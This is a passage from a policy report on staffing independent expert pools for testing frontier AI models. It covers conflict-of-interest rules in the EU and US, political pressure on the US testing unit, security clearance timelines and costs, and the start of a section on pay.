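A ban on research grants would be less practical. Developers usually give the money to universities, and a large university may have grants from several of them, so barring its whole staff would exclude many people who have never benefited. A narrower rule would require experts to disclose grants to their own laboratories and bar them from evaluating the funder's models. It should also cover gifts in kind, such as free use of a model, because a laboratory can come to depend on those too.

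Experts can sell listed shares, so a pool can reasonably ban large direct holdings. Options in a private company are harder to handle because a former employee may have no way to sell them. She would have to avoid evaluating that developer's models, and probably its rivals' models, for as long as she held the options.

Some ties to a developer, such as an expert's past job there or her husband's current one, are outside a pool's control. The pool can still require her to disclose them, and bar her from evaluating that developer's models while her husband works there or for a fixed period after she left.

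The hope of a future job with a developer is the hardest tie to regulate, because a pool cannot detect it if the expert has told nobody. A pool can require experts to report job talks as soon as they begin, and it could bar them from joining a developer for some months after testing that developer's models.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard for independent testing, is weak on several of these ties. Its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator. While he is testing her company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, but people do move between developers and evaluators, and a standard should cover a job offer made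 during a test. The Forum's September letter calls on evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts in general, but its specific prohibitions apply to organisations, not to the people who work for them.

Money can also arrive indirectly, through donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed companies the panel assessed. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the investigation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* notes that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts. It rightly adds that naming donors does not manage their influence. But a ban on every expert whose employer has a donor with AI investments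 could exclude much of the nonprofit sector. An evaluation pool could instead require experts to disclose such donors and keep those experts from evaluating models made by companies in which the donors have a large stake.

### The European rule

Article 68(2) of the AI Act requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation, 2025/454, a member must throughout the two-year term be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider "which could affect their independence".

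Without that last phrase, the ban would be extremely broad, because it covers providers of any AI system, and anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with one. The European Commission's call for applicants left the phrase out and applied the ban at the time of application. Read literally, the call would have excluded a large share of Europe's AI researchers, so officials presumably followed the regulation instead.

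Applicants also complete a declaration of interests. Most of it covers the previous five years, including jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on scientific advisory boards, and research support for applicants or their research organisations. They must also declare current investments worth more than €10,000 in any one company or carrying at least 5% of its votes, patents that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their spouses, children and parents. Article 68(4) of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes members' declarations public and requires the AI Office to manage and prevent conflicts of interest.

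Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or admit her with restrictions. They might keep her out of certain meetings, stop her from drafting an opinion or make her abstain from a vote.

The form would cover only some of the ties in Bak-Coleman's story. The founder would have to declare his former company. His sister's shares would come up only under a final catch-all question, because siblings are not on the list of close relatives. The form has no question about job offers, although applicants promise to report changes, including "upcoming activities".

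Outside experts the Commission appoints to test a model must meet the same independence criterion as panel members, according to Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*. But Article 92 refers only to the criteria in Article 68(2), and the duty to publish a declaration is in Article 68(4). An outside toxicologist could therefore test a model with less public disclosure than a panel member who only advises on one. The Commission could avoid this by having outside experts publish the same declaration.

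The AI Office is developing a score for the organisations that developers bring in as external evaluators. It presented a draft to 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The score would rate evaluators on their qualifications and on their independence from a developer's management, money and operations. Unlike a ban, a score can distinguish between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from one developer and one that gets 80%. However, the office should set a separate minimum for independence, so that excellent staff cannot make up for a serious conflict of interest.

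### The American rules

The United States relies on criminal law to prevent conflicts of interest among special government employees (SGEs), which reservists would be. Under 18 U.S.C. § 208, a federal employee may not participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, such as a contract or investigation, that affects her financial interests. The ban also covers matters that affect the financial interests of her spouse, minor children, outside employer or any organisation with which she is negotiating a job, so it would apply to the sister's offer once the founder began to discuss it. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison.

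The agency can waive the ban in writing under § 208(b)(1) if it judges the interest too small to be likely to affect her work. For SGEs on federal advisory committees, § 208(b)(3) also allows a waiver when the need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict. That broader waiver would suit an American version of the EU's panel but would not normally be available for a reservist who tests models outside such a committee.

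Under a US ethics regulation, 5 C.F.R. § 2635.502, a federal employee should generally stay out of a matter involving a company she worked for or advised within the past year if a reasonable person would question her impartiality. Her agency can still authorise her to take part. The EU's five-year period only determines what an expert has to declare. Neither system automatically bars someone from evaluating a former client's models for longer than a year.

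The American system is also less open. SGEs usually report their interests on a confidential form, though the public can request copies of waivers.

These personal rules mostly don't apply to contractors' staff. The Federal Acquisition Regulation requires agencies to look for organisational conflicts, under provisions long numbered subpart 9.5. An agency hiring Scale AI, for example, would have to consider whether Scale's business with developers could impair its objectivity, but would not necessarily learn that one of Scale's chemists also consulted for a developer. The regulation's rules on contractor employees' personal conflicts apply to people who help agencies with purchasing, and would not normally cover someone who grades a model's answers.

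### One toxicologist under each regime

Suppose a university toxicologist did 40 hours of paid testing for Developer A two years ago. Her laboratory has a grant from Developer B, and she owns shares in a technology index fund that holds stock in several AI companies.

| Regime | Testing A's models | Testing B's models | The index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | Possible after she declares the work, unless officials restrict her | Officials would probably keep her off | Probably no need to declare it unless the holding is very large |
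| US special government employee | Probably allowed | Probably recusal, or written permission | No obstacle up to $50,000 |
| US contractor's staff | Allowed unless the contract forbids it | Allowed unless the contract forbids it | No general rule |

The EU's independence rule would probably let her join the panel. Her job for A ended before she applied, and a grant of this kind is normally a contract between B and the university. But testers often sign confidentiality agreements. If she signed one that is still in force, she arguably still has a contractual relationship with A, and officials would have to decide whether it could affect her independence. The fund is unlikely to matter. If one AI company made up a tenth of it, her indirect stake in that company would exceed €10,000 only if she had more than €100,000 in the fund.

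Once on the panel, she could help design toxicology tests and evaluate models from companies other than B. Her ties would be a smaller obstacle to joining than the call's requirement for a research record on AI or its impacts.

As an SGE, she could probably test A's models because more than a year has passed. B's models are a harder case because the law treats her university's financial interests as her own. The criminal ban applies only if the test could affect those interests fairly directly, which it might if B was about to decide whether to renew the grant. Her own interest would be even clearer if the grant paid part of her salary. Even without such a link, a careful ethics official would keep her off B's models, since a favourable result would be easy to attack.

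Her fund counts as a sector fund, and 5 C.F.R. § 2640.201 exempts holdings of up to $50,000 in funds of the same sector. If she holds more than that, she could sell some, seek a waiver, or avoid evaluating models made by companies in the fund. She could hold any amount of a fund that tracked the whole stock market.

If she worked for a contractor, she could grade B's model while B was funding her laboratory, and the agency might never know unless the contract required her to disclose the grant. If Bak-Coleman reads AEF-1 correctly, a private evaluator that relied on the standard's employment check could also miss her work for A.

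A pool could set stricter rules than either government without losing much. If A and B are among the five developers that have testing agreements with the US government, an evaluator that kept her off both companies' models could still have her test models from the other three. The pool would also lose little by adding a recusal period of two or three years for past clients.

### Panel members who work with developers

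The European Commission's page about the panel has a single file of members' biographies and declarations of interests, so outsiders can look up ties that would stay confidential in the United States. The Commission told applicants that it would ask search engines to leave the declarations out of their results, which makes them harder to find.

The rule is hard to apply to members from organisations that test models with developers' cooperation. Hjalmar Wijk is chief scientist at the evaluator METR, according to METR's *Hjalmar Wijk*. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve which non-public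 evidence METR used, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

These arrangements do not in themselves disqualify Wijk, because the regulation bars only a member's own employment or contract with a provider, and the agreements are with METR. The declaration is broader and covers non-monetary support for a member's research organisation, which arguably includes access to unreleased models.

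The Commission was right to allow for people like this, because few others have tested frontier models from the inside. But METR would need the companies' permission to repeat the exercise, whether or not any money was involved. Bak-Coleman similarly criticizes AEF-1 for not addressing how the prospect of future access can influence a current evaluation.

Former employees can also join the panel. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024, about 20 months before the Commission appointed him. Members must declare ties from the past five years, which include that job, but the ban covers only current ties. An American agency's one-year period would also have expired.

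A declaration lists a member's interests but not what the Commission did about them. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish members' names, CVs and declarations, but it does not mention restrictions or recusals. The European Commission's account of the panel's questions for OpenAI and Anthropic does not name the members who wrote them, so the public cannot tell whether anyone with ties to either company took part. There is no sign that the questions were lenient, but the secretariat could easily publish who worked on each task and who withdrew.

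### Exclude the experts or trust the screening

Before the panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for strictly excluding experts with conflicts of interest. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) contends that AI companies have spent heavily on think tanks and universities to influence regulators indirectly. It quotes David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, as saying that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." ICCL suggests that experts with conflicts could sit on the Act's Advisory Forum instead.

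ICCL also warns that a developer could overturn an EU decision if the experts behind it were not objectively impartial. It cites *D&A Pharma* (Case C‑291/22 P), a successful challenge over a medicine in March 2024. This risk is a good reason for caution even if most experts with ties are honest, because a developer facing a fine would search their declarations for conflicts of interest, and a lenient rule would allow more of them.

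ICCL is less convincing when it says the Commission will easily find enough impartial academics. Its own letter quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the top US antitrust official, who said truly neutral academic experts were "increasingly rare" in a range of fields. If Kanter is right, strict exclusion could leave some fields with very few candidates.

Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, takes the opposite view in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. He says the best AI researchers often have research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work with industry. He considers such ties acceptable if enough other members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. That makes sense when 60 people vote, but it offers little protection when a rapporteur and two contributors do the work, and none when one toxicologist grades an answer alone.

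The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise that would allow each of the panel's working groups up to three experts with industry ties. An entire EU task team would have only three people, so the EU would need a lower cap, perhaps one expert with such ties per team, who could contribute but never serve as rapporteur.

Disclosing a tie does not always satisfy the public. *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that four campaign groups asked the Commission in June 2026 to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. One of their objections was that he chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a considerable stake in AI. That tie was already public knowledge. Snabe is not on the Scientific Panel, and a complaint does not prove misconduct.

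ICCL and Zenner are both writing about AI experts, for whom working with developers is often the best way to stay current. Virologists stay current by working with viruses, and most virologists and toxicologists have probably never had a contract with an AI company. A pool of domain experts can therefore be strict about their developer ties without excluding many of them, and save its exceptions for AI engineers. This could change if developers fund much more biology, as OpenAI and Anthropic are starting to do with their credits for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

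### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The Commission already has some of the necessary evidence. Zenner says that hundreds of people applied for the panel, and that each had to submit a declaration covering five years. Without naming anyone, the Commission could count how many qualified applicants in each field a ban on recent contracts or on laboratory grants would have excluded. There would be little reason not to adopt a ban that excluded one biosecurity expert in 20, but if it excluded half of them, ICCL would need to explain who should do the work.

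The trial of environmental auditors is good evidence about firms that depend on a client for income, but weak evidence about whether small or past ties, such as 40 hours of work two years ago, bias experts. An evaluator could test this directly by giving the same model answers to experts with and without ties, and telling only half of each group which developer built the model. If the tied experts were more generous only when they knew the developer's name, disclosure alone would not be enough. The evaluator could also plant errors in the answers to see whether the tied experts really were better at finding them. Few experts have ties to any one developer, so several evaluators would probably have to combine their results.

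In the meantime, evaluators can hide the developer's name when they ask experts to grade written answers. This helps less in red teaming, because an expert who spends days with a model may well recognise it.

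## Whether a public pool would be independent of government

Hiding a developer's name from an expert can keep her ties to that developer from influencing her grades, but the grades still go to whoever commissioned the test. If a government unit commissioned it, officials decide whether to publish the results. A government that promotes its AI industry, or uses the model in its own agencies, may prefer to withhold a bad result.

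### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

The US testing unit is part of the Commerce Department and was never designed to be independent. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) notes that the unit describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, not as an independent evaluator. But until this year, it published reports on models it had tested.

In April the government hired a new director and fired him within days, according to ABC News. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the unit. Reuters names them as Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

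In June, a week after President Trump signed the order on early access to models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the unit to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. The unit was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. In response, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" but did not explain the pause.

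The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks but had not done so by early November.

On 12 October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said in a statement that Trump had established a "Super Intelligence Force",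 had commissioned a report from his science advisers on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

None of these accounts shows that the White House changed a test result. The administration's explanation is plausible, and some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. Some findings should also be withheld for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help attackers. But the pause applied to CAISSI's public reports in general, not just to dangerous details, and CAISSI had not resumed publishing five months later.

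Outsiders have few other ways to check the work. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know who the evaluators were or what criteria they used. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

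The Commerce Department also weakened its general protection for scientists. On 19 August it removed a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, including commitments against suppressing, delaying or altering data, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026) lists NIST among the agencies whose data could suffer. Both letters are mainly about official statistics, but CAISSI's evaluators could have relied on the same protection. The department had also gone nearly two years without formally replying to any oversight request from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, she wrote in October (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026).

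A pool of outside experts would not have prevented any of this. A toxicologist on loan to CAISSI could grade a model honestly and still never see her findings published. Scale AI, by contrast, published its DualChem benchmark in October, during the pause.

### Would private evaluators be safer?

The Federation of American Scientists argues for a clearinghouse of private auditors partly because it expects the Supreme Court's rulings in *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* to weaken federal agencies.

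*Trump v. Slaughter* is the more important ruling for this argument. Members of the Federal Trade Commission served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two of them, including Rebecca Slaughter, because their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this protection was unconstitutional, because the president must be able to remove at will officials who exercise his executive power. The ruling probably also covers other commissions that can sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

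*Loper Bright* (2024) has less to do with testing because it concerns how courts interpret unclear laws. Courts still generally defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. The ruling would matter more if an agency tried to use an old law to demand access to a model.

Neither ruling explains what happened to CAISSI. The unit had no protected commissioners, and the April firing and the June pause both came before *Slaughter*. But the decision rules out one obvious remedy, turning CAISSI into a regulatory commission whose members the president could not easily dismiss.

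It could also weaken the clearinghouse. If accrediting auditors counts as executive power, the president could fire a director who refused to accredit a favoured firm. The Federation's model, the board that oversees the auditors of public companies, lost some of its protection in 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the rule that barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from removing the board's members without cause.

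Private auditors would still have the advantage that the president could not fire their staff. But private ownership alone would do little to protect unwelcome findings, because a firm that relied on the clearinghouse for work would have a reason to please the government, much as evaluators now have a reason to please developers. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring the clearinghouse to choose among qualified firms at random, letting a firm challenge the loss of its accreditation in court, and giving every auditor the right to publish a summary of its findings.

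Congress could also create a public body that tests models and publishes the results but has no power to regulate. The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power from removal by the president. The Government Accountability Office might be a safer choice because it works for Congress and the president cannot end its head's 15-year term. It would need new staff and secure computers, and it could not order a developer to hand over a model. After *Slaughter*, an American evaluator probably cannot have both legal power over developers and protection from removal by the president.

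### The Commission and its panel

The EU's Scientific Panel has more formal protection than CAISSI, though the European Commission controls much of its work. The Commission selects the members, assigns their tasks, and appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure.

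The European Commission's implementing regulation allows it to dismiss members for breaking the rules on independence or confidentiality, but not for giving an unwelcome opinion. However, Commission officials judge whether a member's contract "could affect" her independence, which gives them some room to find a pretext. They also decide whether to renew her two-year term. A member with a secure university job can risk losing her seat, but one who wants another term may be more cautious.

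If the AI Office refuses to seek documents from a developer for the panel, it must give its reasons. It must also regularly report requests and decisions to the AI Board, which represents the member states. National governments would therefore learn of a pattern of refusals, even if the public never did.

Members can prepare a qualified alert without permission, but the rules are weaker once the AI Office receives it. The office must inform the AI Board before acting on an alert. If it closes the alert instead, the regulation does not require it to tell the board, publish the decision or give reasons. The office could therefore quietly set aside a warning from a majority of the panel, and confidentiality rules might prevent members from discussing the evidence.

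Opinions and recommendations are better protected, because the secretariat must publish them without undue delay. But one of the exceptions covers "strategic interests of the Union", which is vague enough to include an opinion that is merely embarrassing. Any three members can also ask the chair to request a public hearing, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what they concluded. Two biosecurity experts would need to persuade only one colleague and the chair, far fewer people than for an alert.

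On paper, it would be harder for the Commission to silence its panel than it was for the White House to stop CAISSI's reports. The panel's known work has so far helped the AI Office, so no serious dispute has tested these rules.

### Comparing the safeguards

A pool's founders could choose from several protections against political control.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness |
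|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Replacing experts between one test and the next | Short, renewable terms let officials reward agreeable members |
| Removal only for cause | Firing someone over a finding | US courts may not allow it for the head of a body with executive power |
| Duty to publish | Burying a report | Officials can stretch exceptions for security |
| Money set for several years | Cutting the budget in revenge | Officials may still control how the pool spends it |
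| Host outside government | Direct orders to staff | The government can end the contract |
| Several governments sharing a pool | Control by any one of them | They must agree on secrecy and on who may publish |

A duty to publish deserves priority in the United States because it addresses what went wrong at CAISI. Congress could require a public summary within a fixed period after a model's release, such as 60 days, with dangerous details in a secret annex. Officials who withheld the summary would have to explain why to Congress in writing. The president could still dismiss the director, so the requirement should be compatible with *Slaughter*. It would also help honest officials, who could point to the deadline when someone asked them to delay publication.

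Longer terms would help most in the EU. A single four-year term would remove panel members' incentive to please the Commission before renewal, but would make the panel's expertise harder to refresh. The Commission could make a smaller change sooner by publishing how many alerts it receives and why it closes any of them.

Hosting the pool outside government would make it harder for officials to give its staff direct orders. The Federation of American Scientists describes its proposed National AI Laboratory as "independent of commercial interests", but the Commerce Department would pay for it and set its priorities. Hatheway prefers a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, with both public and philanthropic money, that would publish their methods and results. One administration would find it harder to control such a network, though a university that depends on federal grants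 for other research could still feel pressure. An institute that published promptly and had several funders would be better protected from political pressure than one that was only housed outside government.

### Pools shared between governments

The EU's panel already serves 27 governments, and nationality quotas stop any one country from filling it with its own nationals. But national regulators' requests go through the AI Office, so the governments share the panel's membership and services more than they share control over it.

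The international network of AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024, has mainly shared methods. In joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, the institutes agreed on tests, ran them themselves, and compared results. Those exercises did not create a common list of virologists or chemists, and it is unclear whether the network has tried to since.

Sharing experts would protect their findings only if each government could also publish them. If the American and British institutes asked the same toxicologists to grade a model and both received the grades, Britain could still publish them if the American government paused its reports. This would work best for models already on the market, because Britain would still need access to an unreleased model, and the White House could interrupt that access again as it did in September.

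## Security vetting: who may see what, and how long it takes

Before the American and British institutes could share a toxicologist, each would have to decide what she may see. The plans for a US reserve corps would require every member to get a clearance in advance, while the EU's panel relies mainly on signed declarations and controlled access. Much of a pool's work would involve no state secrets, and clearances are a slow way to protect other sensitive information.

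### What needs protecting

Classified threat information is the only material that always requires a clearance. It might include what an intelligence agency knows about a terrorist group's attempts to make a nerve agent, which would help an evaluator choose the steps to test. But question writers don't necessarily need to know why officials chose a topic. For DualChem, government specialists helped define the scope and Scale's chemists wrote the questions. This arrangement lets officials use what they know without sharing it.

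Hazardous scientific detail is often unclassified, and a virologist who grades a model's answers may know most of it already. A leaked file of correct, well-organised answers is a greater danger than what she might learn from grading them. An evaluator can check the grader's identity, employer and references, and keep the answers on a computer that she can't copy them from.

The most useful protections for a developer's trade secrets are a confidentiality agreement and the conflict-of-interest checks that a pool needs anyway. Someone who advises a rival developer could easily pass a clearance investigation but should not read the documents.

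Unreleased models need protection from theft and misuse, especially when testers have removed the safeguards. The evaluator can run the model on its own secure machines and log each session. Many experts need no access to the model, such as the 67 graders in Amazon's trial, who scored written plans.

### Clearance in the United States

O'Brien and colleagues say a Secret clearance usually takes several months. Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive compartmented information, a category of intelligence that needs separate approval, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators have to interview the applicant's family, friends, neighbours and colleagues.

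Newer official figures show shorter waits. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives an average of 148 days from start to decision for Top Secret-level cases in January to March 2026, down from 220 two quarters earlier. Secret-level cases took 85 days. The government's targets are 75 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably include many scientists who have lived or worked abroad.

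Defence contractors' staff wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that they waited an average of 243 days for Top Secret clearance and 197 for Secret in the spring quarter, this time counting every case. More than half of each average wait came after the investigation, while officials decided whether to grant the clearance.

All such figures need some caution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 86% of the timing data it analysed from seven agencies was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Much of the data officials published for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. The agency that runs most investigations now says AI is cutting background checks from months to hours, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). That may be true of individual steps, but the average Top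 Secret-level investigation still took 82 days in spring 2026.

About 80% of people start work after a preliminary check, before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). For Top Secret-level posts, that check took 24 days on average in the spring. To read secrets before the final decision, a new recruit also needs an interim clearance, which can save several months. O'Brien and colleagues report that some agencies rarely grant one, and that others restrict it so heavily that it is of little use.

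Agencies do not always accept each other's clearances. The Defense Department takes about two days to accept existing vetting when someone moves within the department, but an expert who moves between departments may wait weeks or months, even if her clearance is higher than the new job requires. Such delays would be a problem for a pool whose members might work for NIST in March and the Energy Department in June.

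Clearances also lapse. A contractor's employee who goes more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new one, although a recent favourable decision may speed up the process. A pool should plan for the same limit by giving each cleared member some classified work at least every two years, such as a joint exercise that uses classified material.

The US government grants security clearances only to US citizens, which rules out some good candidates. The main substitute is a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen with rare skills see specified information up to Secret level. Agencies also differ on past drug use. Some tolerate almost none, while others disregard use from several years ago, so the same chemist could pass at one agency and fail at another.

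### Classified benchmarks

Security clearance has mattered more since President Trump's executive order of June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models exceed the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners.

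An outside security researcher without a clearance therefore can't help write these benchmarks or check their quality. Austin and Barsky (2026) point out in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that a classified process also limits what developers can learn about the threshold. Experts who work only with the models may face checks too, since the order provides for protections against insider risk.

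There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Attackers could learn from a published benchmark which capabilities the government fears, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers. That dependence would make them a better check on the NSA's technical errors than on political pressure.

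The order's benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so toxicologists and virologists can still do much of their work without a clearance unless the government extends the same approach to biology and chemistry.

### Europe's declarations and Britain's levels

The EU relies more on controlling access to information than on investigating people. The European Commission's implementing regulation does not require experts to have security clearance to join the Scientific Panel. Members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the Commission considers security concerns when it assigns tasks. Before a rapporteur can read a developer's documents, she must promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep them safe. She then gets access through a secure system for a limited time. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a risk to confidentiality.

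This system suits trade secrets and costs little, but it is less useful for intelligence about weapons. Members must follow the Commission's rules on classified information, which generally require a clearance for anything marked EU Confidential or higher. A panel without clearances could judge a developer's biology tests, but it might have to do so without knowing what European intelligence services know about the threat.

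The British government's guide, *National security vetting*, sets out several levels of vetting. The basic standard covers identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record. A Security Check adds credit history and the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Developed Vetting adds a full review of the person's finances and interviews with them and their referees.

| Clearance | What it allows | Time |
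|---|---|---|
| US Secret | Access to Secret information | 85 days on average for the fastest 90%; 197 for all contractor cases |
| US Top Secret | Access to Top Secret information | 148 days on average for the fastest 90%; 243 for all contractor cases |
| UK Security Check | Regular access to Secret material and occasional supervised access to Top Secret | Target of 25 days for 85% of cases |
| UK Developed Vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | Target of 95 days for 85% of cases |

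The British targets come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*, which found that the service was missing them badly. In April 2022 it completed only 7% of Developed Vetting cases on time. Ministers have since told Parliament that the service meets its targets (*United Kingdom Security Vetting*, Jarvis, 2025; *Defence*, Jarvis, 2026), but the government does not publish detailed times. Developed Vetting can still take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*. Even so, Britain can probably clear most specialists for Secret work much faster than the United States can.

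British rules also let someone with only the basic check see Secret material under supervision, in exceptional cases, if a security team authorises it in writing. An evaluator could use this to show a chemist the one page she needs for an afternoon's work without putting her through months of vetting.

### Clearing 200 specialists

Suppose a civilian US agency wants 200 scientists with Top Secret clearances. Assume one in five of those it approaches is not a citizen or declines, and one in ten of the rest withdraws or fails after the investigation starts. Both rates are guesses, though O'Brien and colleagues note that immigrants make up a large share of top AI talent in the United States. The agency would have to approach 280 people and pay for 224 investigations.

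The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency charges civilian agencies $5,890 for a standard Top Secret investigation (DCSA, 2025), so 224 investigations would cost about $1.32 million. If half of the candidates needed checks abroad, at $990 each, that would add $111,000. Continuous vetting, which monitors cleared people for new problems, would cost $83.40 per member each year, or about $17,000 in total. The first-year total is roughly $1.45 million, not counting the agency's own staff or secure rooms. That is about a seventh of the annual budget of NIST's testing unit, but a small sum for the government as a whole.

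The cost doesn't depend much on the guesses. If both rates of loss were twice as high, the agency would have to approach more than 400 people. The cost would rise only to about $1.6 million, though, because people who drop out at the start cost almost nothing. Finding enough willing specialists would be harder than paying for their investigations. Secret clearances would be far cheaper, at $455 per investigation.

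In return, the agency would avoid a wait of about five months whenever it needed someone new for classified work. If the government has a model for only 30 days, even a preliminary check that takes 24 days would leave a new expert less than a week to work on it, and the expert might still not be allowed to see secret material. But the $1.45 million would save time only on tests that use classified material, because other tests don't face this delay.

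### A small cleared pool or a wider one in tiers

O'Brien and colleagues favour clearing reservists in advance because nobody can predict exactly what a crisis will involve. This argument is strong for an emergency reserve and has some force for evaluation, since an ordinary chemistry test might turn up a result that officials want to compare with intelligence. If every member has a clearance, they can all see the same evidence and argue about it as equals.

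Such a pool would lose most non-citizens, along with anyone unwilling to have investigators question their neighbours for a few days' work a year. Academics may also dislike the restrictions on publishing, because people with access to the most sensitive intelligence generally have to submit related writing for government review. The remaining members would come disproportionately from national laboratories and defence contractors. They might be excellent scientists, but they would be less independent of the government, and few outsiders could check their work.

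In a tiered pool, most members would write questions or grade unclassified answers after a check of their identity, qualifications and conflicts of interest. A smaller group would handle hazardous detail and unreleased models on secure computers. Perhaps 30 members would hold clearances, which would cost about $220,000 in the first year on the same assumptions. Tiers would save $1.2 million and, more importantly, allow the pool to include a Canadian virologist or a toxicologist who would never apply for a clearance.

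If only two or three people in each science were cleared, most members could not tell whether a test resembled a real threat. They would have to trust their cleared colleagues, who might overrule a grade without being able to explain why. One illness or conflict of interest among the cleared members could also hold up a test. A wider pool gives more people the chance to leak questions, though the evaluator could limit the damage by showing each person only the part they need.

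For routine tests in biology, chemistry and medicine, the wider pool looks better, because expert judgment is the scarce resource and most of the material is unclassified. The NSA's cyber benchmarks need a small cleared group. A pool that serves both kinds of test should clear its security researchers first, then two or three scientists in each field related to weapons, and leave the rest uncleared until a test requires more cleared experts.

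## Whether a pool could pay enough

Security researchers would also be among the hardest members to pay enough, because AI companies offer them more than the US government can legally pay. Most of the other specialists a pool needs have never had such an offer. People often overlook this difference when they conclude from AI companies' pay for engineers that government cannot compete for experts in general.

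### Engineers and everyone else

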